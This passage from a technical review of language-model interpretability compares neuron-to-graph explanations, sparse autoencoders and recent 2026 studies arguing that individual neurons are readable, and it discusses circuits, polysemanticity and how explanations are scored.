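They pruned the first 16 and looked for wildcards much as the original N2G did. They added one check, inserting a padding token at the beginning to see whether the latent depended on position in the text.

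They illustrate the results with two latents from GPT-2 small. The graph for one had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. That latent seems to respond to words like "pranks" and "puns", so a few exact tokens predict its activation reliably but don't cover all the words that activate it. The graph for the other had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Its examples are full of digits in dates, times and codes, but the graph did not capture what the latent responds to in them.

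Gao and colleagues also used N2G to compare TopK and ReLU autoencoders. Instead of penalizing activity, their TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero. Graphs for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall and at least 0.9 times the precision of graphs for latents from ReLU autoencoders of the same size and similar sparsity, so F1 improved. They attribute this to TopK removing weak, spurious activations. Graphs also did better when an autoencoder had more latents in total and fewer active at once. They did better in earlier layers too, as they had with neurons.

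Gao and colleagues also replaced the activations of the latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the graphs' predictions, decoded the result, and let the model continue from there. The model predicted text better than it would have if they had explained only pairs of adjacent tokens. This is a weak baseline, but the original N2G papers had tested graphs only one neuron at a time and never measured how much of a model's performance they could account for together.

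Gao and colleagues compared autoencoders with one another and did not run the same N2G test on neurons. The 2023 neuron scores can't be used for that comparison because they come from a different model and from the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Gao and colleagues' use of N2G therefore provides no direct evidence that latents are easier to describe than neurons. N2G's advantage in compute did not last long. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, published in October 2024, introduced ways to score explanations in words that required less compute than earlier methods.

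### Doubts about autoencoders

N2G favours latents that respond to particular tokens, and these may be the least interesting ones. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35 to 45% of the latents in a widely used set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others in training text, so an autoencoder can reduce its error by memorising the common ones. Such latents may reflect the statistics of the text more than the model's computation.

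Gao and colleagues found that larger autoencoders are easier for N2G to describe, but Dooms and Wilhelm found that latents in larger autoencoders respond to fewer different tokens. Part of the improvement in N2G scores could therefore come from latents becoming narrower without revealing more about the model.

To fix this, they added a lookup table that supplies a standard vector for each token, leaving the latents to account for the context. The share of latents that activate on a single token by itself then fell below 5%. In a blind comparison, they rated the complexity of 20 latents from each autoencoder on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for the TopK design, though they warn that the sample was small.

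Autoencoders also lose information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40. When Gao and colleagues did the same in GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, still had no single clear meaning, but Gao and colleagues hoped better techniques and larger autoencoders would fix this.

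Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Nanda, raised a more practical objection in March 2025. The team had tried to use autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Probes trained directly on the model's activations did better than probes trained on the autoencoders' latents, and the team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

The usual defence of autoencoders is that they serve a different purpose from probes. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder needs only unlabelled activations and can find properties that nobody thought to label, as with the Arabic script latent. An autoencoder can also help researchers find the parts of a model involved in a known behaviour. Gao and colleagues wrote a prompt, calculated which latents in GPT-2 small most affected the tokens they cared about, and quickly found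 one for profanity. Forcing that latent's activation below zero made the model swear much less, except in some cases where it was copying from the prompt.

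## The renewed case for reading individual neurons

Part of the case for autoencoders was that, when researchers traced which parts of a model produced a given behaviour, circuits made of autoencoder latents were far smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that most of this gap came from measuring neurons in the wrong place.

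### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier circuit studies treated each coordinate of an MLP layer's output as a neuron. But a hidden unit that fires adds a whole vector to that output, so its effect spreads over many coordinates, and a circuit needs many of them to capture what one unit does. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the hidden units, which are neurons in N2G's sense, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

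They measured this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, the researchers replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over the data, and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

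Here M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit averaged out. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone fully reproduces the preference for the right verb. They also ran the reverse test, averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else, where a score near 0 means nothing important lies outside the circuit.

The remaining gap came from how researchers choose the neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on "The parent" to its value on "The parents" and averages how strongly m responds. Neuron circuits chosen this way were still somewhat larger than latent circuits. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, a method that freezes the model's non-linear parts at their values for the given sentence and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, around 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control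 the verb, and both scores were close to perfect at about 200.

The comparison was fair to autoencoders, since a circuit of latents could include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as an extra unit. However, agreement is a narrow and very regular task, and the neurons in a small circuit may not be ones a person can understand.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons that mattered for the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups that Anthropic researchers had found in another model using a method related to the autoencoder. Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer.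 When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried.

The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the experiment provides little evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

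### Were the polysemantic neurons misread?

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes the much broader claim that the best-known evidence for polysemantic neurons was a mistake, and that researchers can study most neurons directly without training an autoencoder first. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. He started OpenAI's project to explain neurons with GPT-4 and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

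Cammarata begins with InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first studied polysemantic neurons closely. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and superposition became the leading explanation. Cammarata blames the architecture instead. When he retrained the model with ordinary later improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, those neurons should have mixed unrelated things.

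In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as a way to store the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

His main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate "poles". A neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative therefore counts as two poles with one job each. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by OpenAI's most generous measure in 2023.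 The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions of success, so cleaner neurons alone cannot explain the change.

He thinks most of the remaining apparent mixtures are cases of what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and develops others from it during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well call it polysemantic. N2G would put "diy" and "do it yourself" in separate parts of the graph, as it would two unrelated phrases.

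Other apparent mixtures of functions result from the tools used to explain neurons. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the text before the neuron fired. In fact, the neuron was often responding to contexts where "boat" came next.

Whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job depends partly on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several tests that researchers use for a single meaning, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, or plays one causal role. A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on the thresholds, especially on how many weak activations he counts. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more than the exact score.

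His account also has to explain why one neuron in the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied fired on both HTTP requests and Korean text, which do not look like one broad category. Even if his reading of individual neurons is right, it removes one piece of evidence for superposition without ruling it out.

Vision models also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image model from 2012, with the principal components of their activations, which are combinations of neurons that capture most of the variation. The components gave more complete and understandable explanations. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata expects old architectures to look messy. Repeating the comparison on one of his retrained models would test his view better.

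### How many neurons matter on each token

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire reported more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the chosen experts' 4,096 neurons and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%.

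If weak activations matter this little, an explanation can concentrate on the strong ones, where a neuron's behaviour is easiest to describe. Elhage and colleagues came to share the worry that a neuron's top examples don't show anything about its weaker activations. This would partly answer that worry, because the weaker activations might be varied but unimportant.

The figure of 92.2% is somewhat overstated because each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. In the LessWrong forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) included the shared expert in the count and found that the test had kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

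The post also extends the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number grew about sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in Granite, over a narrower range of sizes.

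A falling share suggests that each neuron is becoming more selective, which helps when describing neurons one at a time, but explaining a whole prediction still means dealing with the number of neurons involved. The agreement circuit has only 200 neurons because it accounts only for the choice between two verb forms, whereas the 286,000 have to preserve everything the model predicts about the next token.

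Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, and those tokens may already be similar. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The test has not yet been run on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

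### Modes, and tests of the descriptions

For each of a neuron's firings, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons it affected. They then group firings with similar connections into "modes", rather than sorting them by the words that cause them. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest. For example, one neuron that fires mainly for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

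N2G has no equivalent of modes, because its graphs split wherever the wording differs. Modes can group different wordings that the rest of the model processes similarly, and can separate different uses of the same word. But a mode depends on the attribution method used to trace the connections, whereas anyone can check a graph's branches against the text.

The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions in ordinary language. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

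The detection test is much easier than N2G's test. N2G had to predict the exact tokens on which a neuron would fire, in passages that all contained a strong firing somewhere. In the detection test, a description such as "text about American states" could do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because most random passages aren't about American states at all. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness in OpenAI's 2023 scores. The 95% therefore doesn't show that the new descriptions are more precise than N2G's graphs.

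The simulation test is closer to N2G's. The judge model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers measured how far those predictions could make up for switching the neuron off. For strong activations, the predictions made up for 73% of the recoverable damage. This test gives more weight to mistakes that do more harm to the language model's output, whereas N2G's F1 score counts every missed firing equally. Gao and colleagues had done something similar when they replaced the activations of autoencoder latents with N2G's predictions.

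In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, but weaker evidence that they are complete, because matching one of the patterns a neuron responds to is enough to produce a record activation.

N2G and Goodfire both focus on strong activations, but Goodfire includes strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

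### What a neuron adds to the output

Two posts from Anthropic's Fellows Program study neurons through their outputs instead of the inputs that activate them. A neuron can only add a scaled copy of its one output vector to the token's vector, whatever causes it to fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore ask what concept that addition contributes.

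Their example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name. N2G would probably miss it too, because the neuron's gate opens only for negative activations.

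The researchers read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a change at one layer would affect the words the model later produces. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model state a fact wrongly, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

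The 1% figure depends on the quality of the lens. The J-lens averages over many positions in text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The test behind the figure is also narrower than a test of whether neurons are polysemantic. The "John" neuron passes because it adds one name, even though the name belongs to two unrelated people.

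Other work from 2026 still treats neurons as mixtures. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) regard widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental obstacle and build a system of several AI agents to describe a neuron's separate meanings. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split single neurons using only the model's weights. Their method, ROTATE, searches a neuron's weights for "vocabulary channels", which are directions that line up with a small set of words. One of the two models they tested contains the "John" neuron. If an output vector contains several channels, the neuron adds all of them whenever it fires, which seems to conflict with the 1% figure. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because two channels can contain related words and Shone and Dunlap counted only unrelated concepts.

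The difference between a neuron's inputs and its output may also help to explain how neurons perform in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering (pushing the model's behaviour in a chosen direction), their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Steering needs only a clean output, but a detector needs clean inputs, because a neuron that fires on both password crackers and Gospels would raise many false alarms.

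### Groups of neurons, and the choice of text

A neuron can have a clear meaning and still explain little by itself. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Goodfire, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence its output together. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer with the most influence on the next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and divided the resulting graph into groups of up to 128 neurons.

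One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured changes in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. The researchers then kept those six, along with four neurons that rank among the most influential in their layers on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. This produced a median divergence of 0.053.

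Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, even though one of them could produce most of the group's effect alone. An experimenter who switched them off one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them mattered. Other groups lack this redundancy. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Groups like these explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers' on 8.7%, and at least twelve layers' on 3.3%. In a separate, smaller experiment, shuffled groups of neurons explained a single layer's contribution on 3% of prompts. So the method finds something real, but on about 90% of prompts it found no small group that explained even one layer's contribution. Many of the groups it did find do simple things. A language model classified 42.3% of them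 as completing common phrases and only 3.7% as retrieving information or computing.

Shilov and colleagues allow that the true figure could be higher than 10.3%. They looked only at the last token of each prompt, so they would miss a group whose members work at different positions, and each run of the search placed a neuron in only one group. The result is also compatible with Cammarata's claim about single neurons, because a prediction could depend on thousands of neurons that each have one clear function.

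The groups also changed with the text used to find them. Half of the main collection came from educational web pages, and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. In another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects to the choice of text in Goodfire's two earlier publications. The post praises the work but points out that interpretability research began because models can behave in unexpected and harmful ways in situations unlike their training data. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that the apparent meaning of a BERT neuron changed between Wikipedia and novels, even though both are ordinary text.
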